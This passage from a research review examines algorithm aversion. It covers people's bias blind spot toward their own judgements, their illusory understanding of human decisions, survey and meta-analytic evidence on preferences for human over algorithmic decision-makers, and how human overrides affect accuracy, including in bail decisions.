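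The questionnaire problem is also less serious here. Participants did read that guests in general discriminate, but this gave them no more reason to suspect bias in an algorithm trained on their own ratings than in themselves.

Participants saw as much bias in other people's ratings as in those of an algorithm trained on their own ratings. This counts against another possible explanation, that they judged the algorithm harshly because they had heard about algorithmic bias. They judged algorithms and other people alike, and were more lenient only towards themselves.

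It is less clear why participants made the exception. They thought race had influenced the algorithm more than themselves, but that star ratings had influenced both equally. Celiktutan and colleagues think that self-protection and the way people look for evidence both play a part. In an interview for Advanced Science News' *How the bias in algorithms can help us spot our own* (2024), Morewedge explains that people feel threatened by the thought that race affected their ratings. But race could also have affected them without their noticing, whereas they would remember looking at the stars. The airport survey has the same overlap, since the bias that was harder to admit there was also harder to notice.

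Participants with the largest bias blind spots also showed the largest difference between their own ratings and the algorithm's. This connects the result to the earlier questionnaires and makes their findings harder to dismiss as an effect of wording.

In the final experiment, all participants saw their own ratings and could correct them, but some thought the ratings came from an algorithm. These participants were more likely to make corrections, and their final ratings were less biased. This suggests that the original ratings were biased, and that people could reduce the bias once they stopped defending the ratings as their own. An employer might use this to help its reviewers correct themselves. Advanced Science News gives the example of Amazon, which had not measured the gender bias in its hiring until it tested an algorithm based on its past hiring decisions.

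### Professionals

Evidence from forensic science suggests that training and experience do not cure the blind spot. Forensic experts do work such as comparing fingerprints, and their opinions can decide criminal cases. Mandel and colleagues cite surveys by Kukucka and colleagues (2017) and Zappala and colleagues (2018), in which these experts considered bias a problem for other forensic experts but found much less of it in their own judgements. An examiner who believes she is less biased than her colleagues has little reason to accept a precaution such as comparing two fingerprints before learning that the suspect has confessed.

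Judges would also have trouble detecting their own bias by looking inward. In *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017) review experiments and court data showing that the demographic characteristics of judges and of the people before them affect decisions, and that judges rely heavily on intuition. In *The "Hidden Judiciary"*, Guthrie and colleagues (2009) find the same reliance on intuition among administrative law judges, who work in the US executive branch and decide a large share of civil disputes. An intuition comes without a record of what produced it, so a judge who searches her memory for prejudice may find none even if it affected her decision.

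Bias can also be invisible in a single case. Black defendants in the United States seem to fare worse than white defendants in similar situations, as Rachlinski, Johnson and colleagues (2009) note in *Does Unconscious Racial Bias Affect Trial Judges?*. A judge who sentences one defendant at a time can give a plausible reason for each sentence, and she would have to compare hundreds of sentences to see whether race made a difference. Her sincere assurance that she is fair is therefore weak evidence, and a court would learn more from her record, though this doesn't show that judges overrate their own impartiality.

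A reviewer who works with an AI may also have picked up more of its bias than she realises, as people did in Glickman and Sharot's moving-dots experiment.

### Why a judge seems easier to understand than a program

People may also think they know how others reach decisions. In 2013, an American, Eric Loomis, pleaded guilty to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. A court sentenced him to six years, relying partly on an algorithm that rated him as likely to reoffend. Loomis appealed because the algorithm was proprietary and he could not find out how it had assessed him. *The Human Black-Box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) points out that judges routinely assess defendants without explaining how, and that this causes much less concern.

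Researchers have suggested that people overestimate how well they understand human decisions. They tested this in three experiments, each with about 400 people recruited online. Each participant considered either a human or an algorithm performing the same task. Some immediately rated how well they understood the decision process, from 1 to 7, while others first had to explain it in detail.

| Task | Human, rated straight away | Human, rated after explaining | Algorithm, rated straight away | Algorithm, rated after explaining |
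|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing whether a defendant will reoffend | 5.35 | 3.22 | 3.96 | 3.03 |
| Assessing job applicants from video interviews | 5.92 | 3.74 | 4.15 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosing a disease from MRI scans | 4.69 | 2.94 | 3.17 | 2.61 |

People who rated their understanding straight away thought they understood the human decision-maker much better than the AI. Having to explain the process first lowered their ratings for both, but more for the human, so most of the difference disappeared. For the job interviews, a gap of 0.8 remained.

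Bonezzi and colleagues think people imagine how they would make the decision themselves and assume that another human does the same. In a fourth experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and told others that it is very difficult. Participants rated how well they understood a judge's or an algorithm's method before and after trying to explain it. Ratings for the judge fell by 1.38 points among those told the task was easy and by 0.48 among those told it was difficult. Ratings for the algorithm fell by 0.72 and 0.91 points respectively, a difference that chance could easily produce. So making people more confident in their own understanding led them to overestimate their understanding of the judge more, but not their understanding of the algorithm.

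In another experiment, people overestimated how well they understood a radiologist by 1.06 points, but by only 0.36 points when they first described how they differed from the radiologist. Describing how they differed from an algorithm did not significantly change how much they overestimated their understanding of it.

"Illusion" may be too strong a word for all of this. People can understand something without being able to explain it, as most cyclists can balance but can't say how. Someone who has never studied sentencing may still know that a judge will care about remorse or a previous conviction, and may be able to anticipate an argument that would persuade her. But Loomis could not learn from that kind of knowledge whether his appearance had influenced a judge, and if he asked her, she might sincerely give him the wrong answer.

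### From overrating oneself to rejecting an algorithm

The bias blind spot can explain why professionals resist a decision aid. If a loan officer thinks she is less biased than she is, she will see too little need for a program that might make her decisions fairer. People also seem less willing to use an algorithm when the alternative is their own judgement. Logg and colleagues found this with forecasts, but there the question was accuracy. Overconfidence in one's accuracy is different from a bias blind spot, since a teacher may think she treats every pupil fairly and still doubt that her marks are accurate.

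The closest evidence of a link comes from driving. *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, 2021) connects drivers' belief that they are better than average with a demand for safer self-driving cars. If a self-driving car crashes 20% less often than the average driver, someone who thinks she crashes 30% less often than average will consider the car more dangerous than her own driving. If most drivers think this and many of them are wrong, many will refuse cars that would have prevented some of their crashes.

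Most drivers can be right that they are safer than average. If nine drivers have one crash each and a tenth has eleven, the average is two, and nine of the ten have fewer crashes than average. To know how much of the demand for safety comes from drivers overrating themselves, researchers would have to compare drivers' opinions of themselves with their crash records.

The driving evidence is also about skill, while the bias blind spot is about impartiality. A driver compares the car with herself, but a defendant cannot decide his own case, so a high opinion of his own fairness gives him no direct reason to prefer a judge to an algorithm. He would also have to think the judge is less biased than the algorithm.

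In the Airbnb and driver experiments, participants saw as much bias in other people's ratings as in the algorithm's, which suggests that people don't automatically credit others with the impartiality they see in themselves. If defendants see judges in the same way, the blind spot would make them suspicious of both judges and algorithms, and might even lead some to prefer the algorithm.

People might still extend their trust in themselves to someone they know well. In the first Stanford survey, students also rated one of their parents, and they thought the parent was about as unbiased as themselves. A patient might make the same exception for a doctor she has known for 20 years, but a defendant meeting a judge for the first time has less reason to.

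People also tend to imagine that others decide as they would. If the defendant thinks he would judge a case fairly, he may expect the judge to do the same. In a further experiment on recruiting, Bonezzi and colleagues found that the illusion of understanding human decisions increased trust in them. They caution that the illusion could also lead people to favour algorithms, depending on what they find when they examine their own thinking. Someone who knows he would be tempted to punish a rude defendant may expect a judge to be tempted too.

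This explanation is hard to reconcile with the blind spot, since it requires people to see others as similar to themselves, while the blind spot leads them to see others as more biased. Which view people take may depend on what they are asked to consider. Celiktutan and colleagues told participants about a specific bias and asked them to look for it. In the loan experiment by Mok, Nanda and Anderson, participants gave a general opinion of identical assessments, and they rated a human analyst as fairer than a statistical model. People may assume a human is fair until someone points out a particular way she could be biased.

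To establish the link, researchers would have to change people's opinion of their own impartiality and see whether their choices changed too. They could begin with the Airbnb task, varying the hosts' names at random to measure how much race affected each participant's ratings. They would show a randomly chosen half of the participants their own results. Everyone would then choose who should make another set of decisions, with real money at stake. Some would choose between themselves and an algorithm, and others between a stranger and the same algorithm, after seeing how accurate and how biased the algorithm and the stranger had been.

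If the blind spot makes people prefer their own judgement to an algorithm's, participants who had seen evidence of their own bias should choose themselves less often. That result would help explain why a loan officer resists the bank's program. To explain the defendant's preference, the evidence would also have to make participants less willing to choose the stranger. The researchers should include people affected by the decisions, such as hosts whose income depends on them, because they may want different things from a decision-maker than people who imagine making the decisions themselves. If learning about their own bias did not change the affected people's choices, the blind spot would be a poor explanation of why a defendant wants a human judge.

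## How much people give up to keep a human decision-maker

People may accept some extra mistakes to have a human decide. An ordinary poll cannot measure how many, because respondents lose nothing by asking for a human. Researchers can instead describe a human and an algorithm that perform differently, and find how much better the algorithm must be before people choose it. They can also let people choose the decision-maker and pay them according to its decision.

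### The price in crimes and defaults

Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, surveyed about 9,000 American adults in mid-2022. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once. The researchers set each feature at random so they could work out how much it affected the choice.

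About half the respondents considered whether defendants should wait for trial in jail, and the others considered bank loans. Each respondent chose one decision-maker from each of ten pairs. A third of respondents always compared a human with an algorithm, while the rest compared two humans or two algorithms.

A table described each decision-maker's performance. It gave the percentage of defendants who committed a crime after being mistakenly released, or the percentage of borrowers who defaulted. It also gave separate false positive rates for white people and minorities, meaning the percentage of low-risk people in each group whom the decision-maker jailed or refused a loan. Every figure was a random whole number, from 10 to 50 for pretrial release and from 0 to 10 for loans.

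The humans and the algorithms therefore performed equally well on average. Respondents still chose the judge 53.8% of the time and the algorithm 46.2%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. For loans the gap was 4.3 points.

Bansak and Paulson estimate that an algorithm would need a crime rate about 8 points lower than an otherwise identical judge's to be chosen as often. This seems to be about twice the true figure for a direct choice between the two. In their main regression, which pools all the pairs, each extra point on the crime rate made respondents 1.1 points less likely to choose a decision-maker. Dividing the 7.6-point gap by 1.1 gives about 7, so the estimate of 8 probably comes from a similar division using only the pairs of a human and an algorithm.

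But when respondents must choose one of two, every point the algorithm gains is a point the judge loses. An improvement that gains the algorithm 1.1 points narrows the gap by 2.2. The algorithm only has to rise from 46.2% to 50%:

chance of choosing the algorithm (%) = 46.2 + 1.1 × (judge's crime rate − algorithm's crime rate)

Respondents would choose the algorithm half the time if its decisions led to a crime rate about 3.5 points lower than a human's. Halving Bansak and Paulson's own figure puts that difference at 4 points. If the crime rate were 8 points lower, respondents would choose the algorithm about 55% of the time.

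The same calculation works for the other measures. Each row shows how far one measure would have to favour the algorithm if the others were equal.

| Measure | Effect of one point, pretrial release | Advantage needed, pretrial release | Effect of one point, loans | Advantage needed, loans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime or default rate | 1.1 | 3.5 points | 4.3 | 0.5 points |
| False positive rate, minorities | 0.8 | 4.8 points | 3.6 | 0.6 points |
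| False positive rate, white people | 0.6 | 6.3 points | 2.6 | 0.8 points |
| Difference between the two false positive rates | 0.2 | 19 points | 0.8 | 2.7 points |

The correction matters most in the last row. Bansak and Paulson conclude that no improvement in racial fairness could offset the preference for a judge, because the algorithm would need an advantage of more than 40 points, the largest possible difference. If the true figure is about half that, an algorithm with equal false positive rates for both groups could be as popular as a judge whose rates differed by about 20 points. This estimate is rough because the effect of one point is so small that rounding can change the result considerably.

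For 1,000 defendants, a difference of 3.5 to 4 percentage points means 35 to 40 more people who commit a crime after release. At that difference, respondents would choose the judge and the algorithm equally often. Not every respondent would accept it to keep the judge, and many chose the algorithm even when it had no advantage.

Careless answers probably don't distort this figure much. If some respondents clicked at random, their answers would shrink both the measured preference for the judge and the measured effect of the crime rate, so the ratio between them would stay about the same.

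The range of numbers that respondents saw is a more serious problem. Raising the crime rate from 10 to 50, its full range, changed the chance of being chosen by about 44 points (40 × 1.1). Raising the default rate from 0 to 10 changed it by about 43 points (10 × 4.3). The other measures also had nearly the same effect across their full ranges in both scenarios, although the range was four times as wide for pretrial release. Respondents may have judged whether a number was high or low compared with the others they had seen, without thinking much about how many crimes or defaults it stood for.

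If so, people would have accepted only about 9 extra crimes per 1,000 defendants to keep a human judge, instead of 35, had Bansak and Paulson shown crime rates from 0 to 10 percent. The similarity between the scenarios could be a coincidence, since crimes and unpaid loans are different harms. But a court should not treat 35 per 1,000 as the number of extra crimes the public would accept to keep its judges.

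Respondents judged humans and algorithms by nearly the same standards, caring most about the crime or default rate and least about the difference between racial groups. They also cared less about that difference than they said. When Bansak and Paulson asked directly about pretrial release, 26% named equal false positive rates as the most important goal, and 20% named low rates. Yet in their choices, respondents valued removing a 20-point racial difference about as much as cutting both groups' false positive rates by 3 points. Some may not have worked out the difference, which the table did not display, but those who spent longer on the survey gave it no more weight.

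### Doubts about the figures

Respondents who read that an algorithm and a judge perform equally well may not believe it. After respondents made the ten choices, Bansak and Paulson asked them whether humans or algorithms are better at keeping crime or defaults low in the real world, and which are fairer. The table covers respondents who chose between a human and an algorithm. The figures for the choices of people with mixed views are approximations derived from the other figures.

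| Who does better in the real world | Share of respondents, pretrial release | Chose the human | Share of respondents, loans | Chose the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans on both counts | 38% | 63% | 31% | 59% |
| Each on one count | 29% | about 53% | 31% | about 53% |
| Algorithms on both counts | 33% | 44% | 38% | 46% |

Without the people who thought judges were better on both counts, the algorithm would have received about 52% of the choices. Bansak and Paulson say in an extended abstract of the study that these people drive the average preference for humans.

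Some respondents may have picked the judge because they did not believe the algorithm's stated crime rate. Suppose a respondent sees a crime rate of 30% for both decision-makers but thinks developers exaggerate how well their programs work. She treats the algorithm's figure as 35% and picks the judge. She gives up no accuracy by her own estimate, so her choice does not show that she would accept extra crimes to have a human.

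Respondents gave their opinions about the real world after choosing, so someone who had picked the judge eight times out of ten may have given opinions that justified those choices. Respondents may also have had in mind something the table left out, such as a judge's ability to notice that a defendant is frightened of a co-defendant. Bansak and Paulson had not planned this analysis in advance, which is another reason for caution.

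Disbelief may not explain all of the preference for humans, since people with mixed views leaned slightly towards the human. But that could also reflect beliefs about performance, because respondents cared more about preventing crime than about racial fairness. Someone who thought judges were better at preventing crime and algorithms were fairer would still have had a reason to pick the judge.

*On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) tested whether information about the decision-maker changes people's choices. Nationally representative samples in six countries chose between a human and an algorithm in ten scenarios, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred the human. A short description of the human's expertise raised the share who preferred the human by 3 percentage points, while a short description of the data behind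 the algorithm lowered it by 11. Giving people both descriptions lowered it by 8 points, the sum of the two separate effects.

People probably already know that a doctor has trained for years, but many have little idea what an algorithm's advice is based on, so they could learn more from the description of the data. That description still didn't include how often the algorithm was right, so the remaining majority shows algorithm aversion only in the loose sense. Kaiser and colleagues consider the effects of information relatively modest.

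Experience with algorithms was more closely related to people's choices. Participants who had had good experiences with algorithms preferred the algorithm to a human when they also read about its data. Those experiences may have led them to prefer it, but people who already liked algorithms may also have used them more and remembered them more favourably.

### Cost, speed and accuracy

*Worse Than Human?*, by Bambauer and Risch, describes a survey that gave people practical reasons to switch between a human decision-maker and an algorithm. Respondents imagined one of four decisions about themselves: whether they would win a coffee shop gift card, have to pay a traffic fine, get a bank loan or join a clinical trial of a promising treatment. The survey software randomly assigned the decision to a human or an algorithm. Respondents then read how the two compared and could switch to the other.

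When both decision-makers had low error rates, 60% of respondents chose the human, compared with 64% when both had high error rates and 65% when the error rates were unknown. Telling respondents that the two were equally accurate reduced the preference by at most 5 points, so fear that the algorithm would make more mistakes cannot explain much of it, unless respondents doubted the error rates they were given.

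A 60–40 split is a gap of 20 points, much larger than the 4.3 points that Bansak and Paulson found for loans. The difference may come from how the studies were designed. Bansak and Paulson's pairs of decision-makers nearly always differed in performance, often by a lot, and those differences determined many of the choices. When Bambauer and Risch described a human and an algorithm as equal in every respect, people could choose only by the type of decision-maker, so even a slight preference could determine their choice.

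Respondents readily gave up their preference for a human when the algorithm had an advantage. They were significantly more favourable to the algorithm when it was cheaper, faster or more accurate, and cost affected their choices even more than accuracy. Their preference for a human grew only slightly as the stakes rose, and the decision-maker's access to their private information made no significant difference. The initial random assignment had a larger effect than the stakes.

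People cared more about cost than about accuracy, perhaps because a lower price benefits every customer, while a lower error rate benefits only customers whose cases would otherwise have been decided wrongly. A bank could therefore win customers over to a program by making it cheap, even if the program made more mistakes than the bank's staff, so customers' willingness to use a program is weak evidence that it decides well.

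Some people keep a human decision-maker even when a machine is much more accurate. In this survey, 28% stayed with an error-prone human, and in Bigman and Gray's experiment, 28% stayed with a doctor who had 200 more failures per 1,000 operations than the machine. Some of these people may think a machine should never make such decisions, so the average amount of accuracy people will give up does not describe them.

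Bambauer and Risch deliberately left out more serious decisions, such as criminal sentences, where they think people may reasonably refuse to trade accuracy for lower costs. So their conclusion that people mildly prefer a human decision-maker applies to everyday decisions.

### Choices that affect people's pay

Respondents' answers in these surveys did not affect whether they went to jail or got a loan. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports an experiment in which the decision affected how much participants earned. The researchers recruited 212 people, nearly all students, through a laboratory at the University of Hamburg. Participants earned tokens from a coin toss, from counting zeros and from solving a puzzle, which stood for luck, effort and talent. The researchers then put them in pairs, and a decision-maker could leave each kind of token with the people who had earned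 it, split it evenly or give it all to one person.

Participants could choose an uninvolved person or an algorithm to make this decision. The researchers told the person only to make a fair decision and paid her the same whatever she did. They had built the algorithm from an earlier survey of 506 people. For example, when one partner had earned 100 tokens through effort and the other none, 76% of respondents left the tokens alone, so the algorithm did the same with 76% probability. Participants knew that the algorithm followed patterns in a survey about fair distributions, but not how it turned them into decisions.

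Participants chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. The 1,152 choices are not independent, because each of the 192 participants who could choose did so six times, with different partners. But a majority this large would be unlikely to arise by chance even if each participant's six choices counted as only one.

Chugunova and Luhan expected people to choose the algorithm because it was impartial. To test this, they asked everyone which of two paintings they preferred and, in some sessions, revealed the answers. People sometimes favour others who share their taste, so a participant could now worry that the human would favour her partner, or hope that the human would favour her. Participants chose the algorithm about as often either way, 63% of the time when the preferences were secret and 64% when they were revealed. The difference in taste may have been too trivial to worry anyone, so the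 result doesn't show that people would ignore a real risk of racial bias.

Participants later saw each decision and rated its fairness and their satisfaction with it. They were slightly more satisfied when a human had made the decision, even after Chugunova and Luhan took the outcome into account. They were most dissatisfied with decisions that followed no consistent principle, such as rewarding effort but not talent. The algorithm made more of these, 13% against 3% for the humans, because it treated each kind of token separately.

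An authority that let people choose their decision-maker might therefore find that most picked the algorithm and then liked its decisions a little less than a human's. People find it hard to predict what will satisfy them, so their initial choice does not settle which procedure they will accept in the end.

Differences in whose views the algorithms represented may explain why this result seems to conflict with the first experiment by Jauernig, Uhl and Walkowitz, where most workers chose a human to divide their earnings. The computer in that experiment applied a rule that one person had voted for, and the human could depart from the rule. The Hamburg algorithm represented the views of hundreds of people, while the human was a stranger who might have unusual ideas about fairness. Participants may have been choosing many people's judgement over one person's, and they might have liked a panel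 of 500 humans just as much. Chugunova and Luhan found that people who disliked risk were no more likely to choose the algorithm, which counts somewhat against this explanation, but the experiment cannot rule it out because it did not include a human panel for comparison.

### Paying to choose for oneself

The Hamburg participants could not make the decision themselves. When people can, they may value the choice for its own sake. Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) tested this in *The intrinsic value of choice* with a game in which people could win or lose money, and could either decide for themselves or delegate. Participants paid to keep control more often than would have maximised their earnings.

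The preference remained after the researchers accounted for how good participants thought they were at the task, so overconfidence does not fully explain it. Participants also seemed to know that they were giving up money. If so, they were paying for something they wanted, and calling their choice a mistake would require a reason to think they should not want it.

This helps to reconcile the experiments that paid people for good results. When Logg and colleagues made a bonus depend on a forecast, the share of people who chose the algorithm was 22 percentage points lower when the alternative was their own forecast than when it was a stranger's. Overconfidence, the pleasure of choosing, or both could explain the difference. Either could also explain why some participants in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues lost money by betting on themselves, but neither explains why some bet on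 a stranger.

Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices about serious matters or real choices involving small sums. Bansak and Paulson asked about jail, but respondents lost nothing by answering carelessly. The Hamburg participants earned an average of €8.72 for 45 minutes. A defendant whose liberty was at stake might behave differently from either group.

### What two meta-analyses found

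Two teams published meta-analyses in 2025, combining the results of many earlier experiments. They measured the preference with Cohen's *d*, the difference between the average responses to the AI and to the human, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much responses vary). Here a negative *d* means that people responded better to the human. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen response to the human will be more favourable than one to the AI about 56% of the time when *d* is −0.2, and about 64% of the time when *d* is −0.5.

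*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from experiments with 76,142 people and found an average effect size (*d*) of −0.21. Bansak and Paulson's gaps are smaller when converted to the same scale, at about −0.15 for pretrial release and −0.09 for loans.

Results vary widely around the average. A similar new experiment could plausibly find anything from −1.20 (a very strong preference for the human) to +0.78 (a strong preference for the AI), according to *Descriptive Statistics*, the statistical output for this meta-analysis. Some of the variation depends on what people had to judge.

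| Type of comparison | Number of results | Average *d* |
|---|---|---|
| AI performs better than the human | 35 | −0.11 |
| AI and human perform equally well | 102 | −0.23 |
| AI performs worse | 28 | −0.53 |
| Human is an expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| Human is not an expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| AI has extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| AI has limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| Law and public safety | 28 | −0.45 |
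| Operations and management | 167 | −0.12 |

The top row comes closest to measuring algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Its figure of −0.11 is not significantly different from zero, so there is no clear evidence that people prefer the human when the AI performs better. There is also no clear evidence that on average they prefer the AI, as they would if they cared only about performance. Only 35 results cover this case, and 275 of the 440 are not classified by how well the AI performed.

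Real incentives seem to make little difference. The average was −0.16 in experiments where participants' answers had consequences for them and −0.22 in the others, a gap that chance could easily produce. The separate comparisons offer only weak support for the claim, made in the abstract by Zehnle and colleagues, that aversion shrinks as experiments become more realistic. Aversion was slightly weaker when researchers measured behaviour instead of opinions and slightly stronger in field settings than elsewhere, but neither difference was statistically significant.

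Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, tried to predict when people would prefer an AI or a human decision-maker. They combined 442 results from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Raters judged whether people would see AI as more capable than humans at each task, and whether the task needed attention to the individual. People preferred the AI when it seemed more capable and individual attention was unnecessary (average *d* = 0.27). They preferred the human in all other tasks (average *d* = −0.50).

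According to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as forecasting a product's sales. They are reluctant to let it diagnose skin cancer, even though it has proved at least as good at this as people, because they want to be diagnosed as individuals. People involved in the same process can disagree about whether it needs individual attention. A recruiter may consider sorting CVs impersonal, while an applicant wants somebody to notice what is unusual about hers.

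This explanation fits many of the results, including the uniqueness neglect that Longoni and colleagues found among patients. The pattern also held in several checks in the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*. After the researchers removed eight extreme results, the averages were 0.27 for impersonal tasks where AI seemed capable and between −0.36 and −0.47 for the other three groups of tasks.

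One of these checks concerns the idea that people want humans for emotional tasks. Where AI seemed capable, people were at least as favourable to it for emotional tasks (average 0.18) as for unemotional ones (0.07). Where it seemed less capable, they preferred humans for both (−0.50 and −0.53). Emotion may therefore matter mainly because people think machines are bad at emotional tasks, although both groups of tasks varied a great deal.

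The ratings are limited because they came from coders who read about the tasks, not from the experiments' participants, and because they describe how capable AI seems, not how it performed. If coders tend to rate AI as capable at tasks where they would be happy to use it, their ratings will predict people's preferences without explaining them. The meta-analysis also includes the experiments by Dietvorst, Logg, Longoni, Bigman and their colleagues, so it organises evidence already described here more than it adds to it.

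The two teams disagree about robots. Qin and colleagues found that people viewed physical robots more favourably than algorithms, whereas Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion was by far the strongest for robots, at −0.83. That figure rests on only 13 results, so a few unusual experiments could have produced it. Differences between types of AI are evidently less certain than the pattern for capability, which is broadly the same in both meta-analyses.

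### Whether aversion is falling

Zehnle and colleagues found that aversion to AI had weakened. The average *d* was −0.42 for experiments published from 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 for those published from 2020. Aversion weakened most in how people felt about the AI, from −0.60 to −0.17. It went from −0.31 to 0.02 in judgements of performance or competence, and from −0.32 to −0.19 in what people did or intended to do. In the recent experiments, people judged AI about as competent as humans but still liked and used it a little less.

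The decline may not mean that anyone changed their mind. Researchers have studied different tasks in different years, and aversion would appear to fall if they switched from studying parole and surgery to studying shopping recommendations. The newest experiments in this meta-analysis date from 2023, and Qin and colleagues included none published after 2022, so neither provides much evidence about how people have reacted to the spread of generative AI since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

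*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann et al., 2025) compares two surveys that asked the same questions in Switzerland, one of about 1,500 people before ChatGPT's release and one of a similar number afterwards. The share who found AI completely unacceptable in the decisions they were asked about rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. The surveys cover one country and cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, but the results do not fit the idea that people accept AI more as they become familiar with it.

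Both trends may be real, because many of the experiments asked people to compare an AI with a human at a particular task, while the Swiss survey asked whether AI should make decisions with serious effects on people's lives. Someone may come to think that AI is good at particular tasks and, for that reason, start to worry about where governments and employers will use it. The strong majorities that Kaiser and colleagues found in favour of humans also came from scenarios with serious risks. Aversion to AI for everyday tasks was probably weaker by the early 2020s than a decade before, but there is no good evidence that it has fallen for decisions such as bail.

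## Whether a human reviewer improves decisions, and which designs help

Human review is a possible compromise between people who want accurate decisions and people who want a human to make them. It makes decisions more accurate only if the reviewer corrects more of the algorithm's mistakes than she introduces.

### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a bank's program approves or rejects 100 loan applications and gets 90 right. A loan officer reviews them all and reverses 20 decisions, 5 of which were wrong. The officer corrects those 5 errors but introduces 15 new ones, so accuracy falls from 90 to 80 percent.

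change in correct decisions = overrides of errors − overrides of correct decisions

Overrides therefore raise accuracy only if more than half of them fall on the algorithm's errors. The officer has some ability to spot mistakes, since she overrides half of the program's errors (5 of 10) and only one in six of its correct decisions (15 of 90). But only 25% of her overrides fall on errors, so she still makes the bank's decisions worse.

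The same reviewer would improve the decisions of a weaker program. If the program got 70 of the 100 right, she would correct 15 of its 30 errors and wrongly change about 12 of its correct decisions, so accuracy would rise to about 73%. As a program improves, it leaves a reviewer fewer errors to correct and more correct decisions to change wrongly, so if a bank upgrades its program and keeps the same reviewers, they may start to lower accuracy instead of raising it.

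The threshold of one half applies only if all errors are equally bad. Suppose a program reads scans, and missing a tumour is nine times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. A doctor who overrides the program's all-clears does more good than harm if more than one in ten of her overrides finds a tumour. When there are more than two options, the threshold is above one half, because a reviewer can replace one wrong answer with another.

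This arithmetic also leaves out purposes other than accuracy, since it would count a clerk's deliberate exception to a rule as a mistake.

### People and AI working together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The table gives Hedges' *g*, an effect size similar to Cohen's *d*. A positive figure means the combination did better.

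| Comparison | Average *g* |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | 0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, for choices among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating content | 0.19 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The same, where people were better alone | 0.46 |

AI usually helped people, but an organisation that wanted only the best result would have done better, on average, to use either the person or the AI alone, whichever was stronger. The gain on tasks that involved creating content could be due to chance, but the difference between those tasks and choosing among options probably isn't.

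The right comparison depends on which options are available. A hospital that will never let an AI diagnose patients by itself should compare doctors with AI to doctors without it, and on that comparison the combination did well. A court that could let an algorithm decide by itself would learn more by comparing the combination with either the judge alone or the algorithm alone, whichever performs better.

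The contrast in the last two rows arises partly because a weak AI leaves people more errors to correct. But people's own ability seems to matter too. In one set of experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, an AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People alone were right about 55% of the reviews and 81% of the birds. With the AI's help, they were right about 69% of the reviews, which was worse than the AI alone, and 90% of the birds, which was better than either alone. The AI was equally accurate in both tasks, so its accuracy cannot explain the difference. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. People and the AI may also have tended to misjudge different birds but the same reviews.

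Newer AI does not seem to have removed the loss. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 review found no overall effect in either direction in studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have suggested an improvement. The same team then reviewed generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which combined 1,955 results from 420 papers and found that people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results also allowed a comparison with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, and in those the combination did worse (*g* = −0.35).

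These figures need more caution than those from 2024, because AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. They also left out work that had not passed peer review, so many of the experiments probably used models that developers have since replaced. The outcomes include speed and creative quality as well as correct decisions.

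An organisation may still benefit from adding a human reviewer who lowers accuracy. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate. If people would otherwise refuse to use a good algorithm, they could be better off with a somewhat worse version that they accept.

### Judges who override bail recommendations

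Unlike most participants in experiments, judges decide about real defendants and can see facts that a risk score leaves out. As described earlier, Angelova and colleagues found that 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The study covered 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode it in 18% of cases, jailing 12% of the people it would have released and releasing 54% of those it would have jailed.

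A judge who releases more people than the algorithm recommends will usually see more of them miss court, even if she judges their risk well. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. At equal release rates, the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, to the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again.

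The comparison requires an estimate of what jailed defendants would have done if released. The court assigned judges roughly at random within a shift, so the researchers could plot each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released. They then extended the trend to an imaginary judge who releases everyone, and estimated that 14.7% of all defendants would have missed court or been arrested again.

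If all defendants had been released, about 14.7% would have missed court or been arrested again, so a judge who chose whom to release by lottery would see about the same rate. The judges' actual rate seems to have been about 16%, since an increase of 2.4 points was about 15% of the average. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random. Among the people the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimated rate was 13.8%, only about a point lower than with a lottery.

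The law in this court allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They might still have pursued other goals, but the results were similar when the researchers looked only at violent crime or at defendants of a particular race or age.

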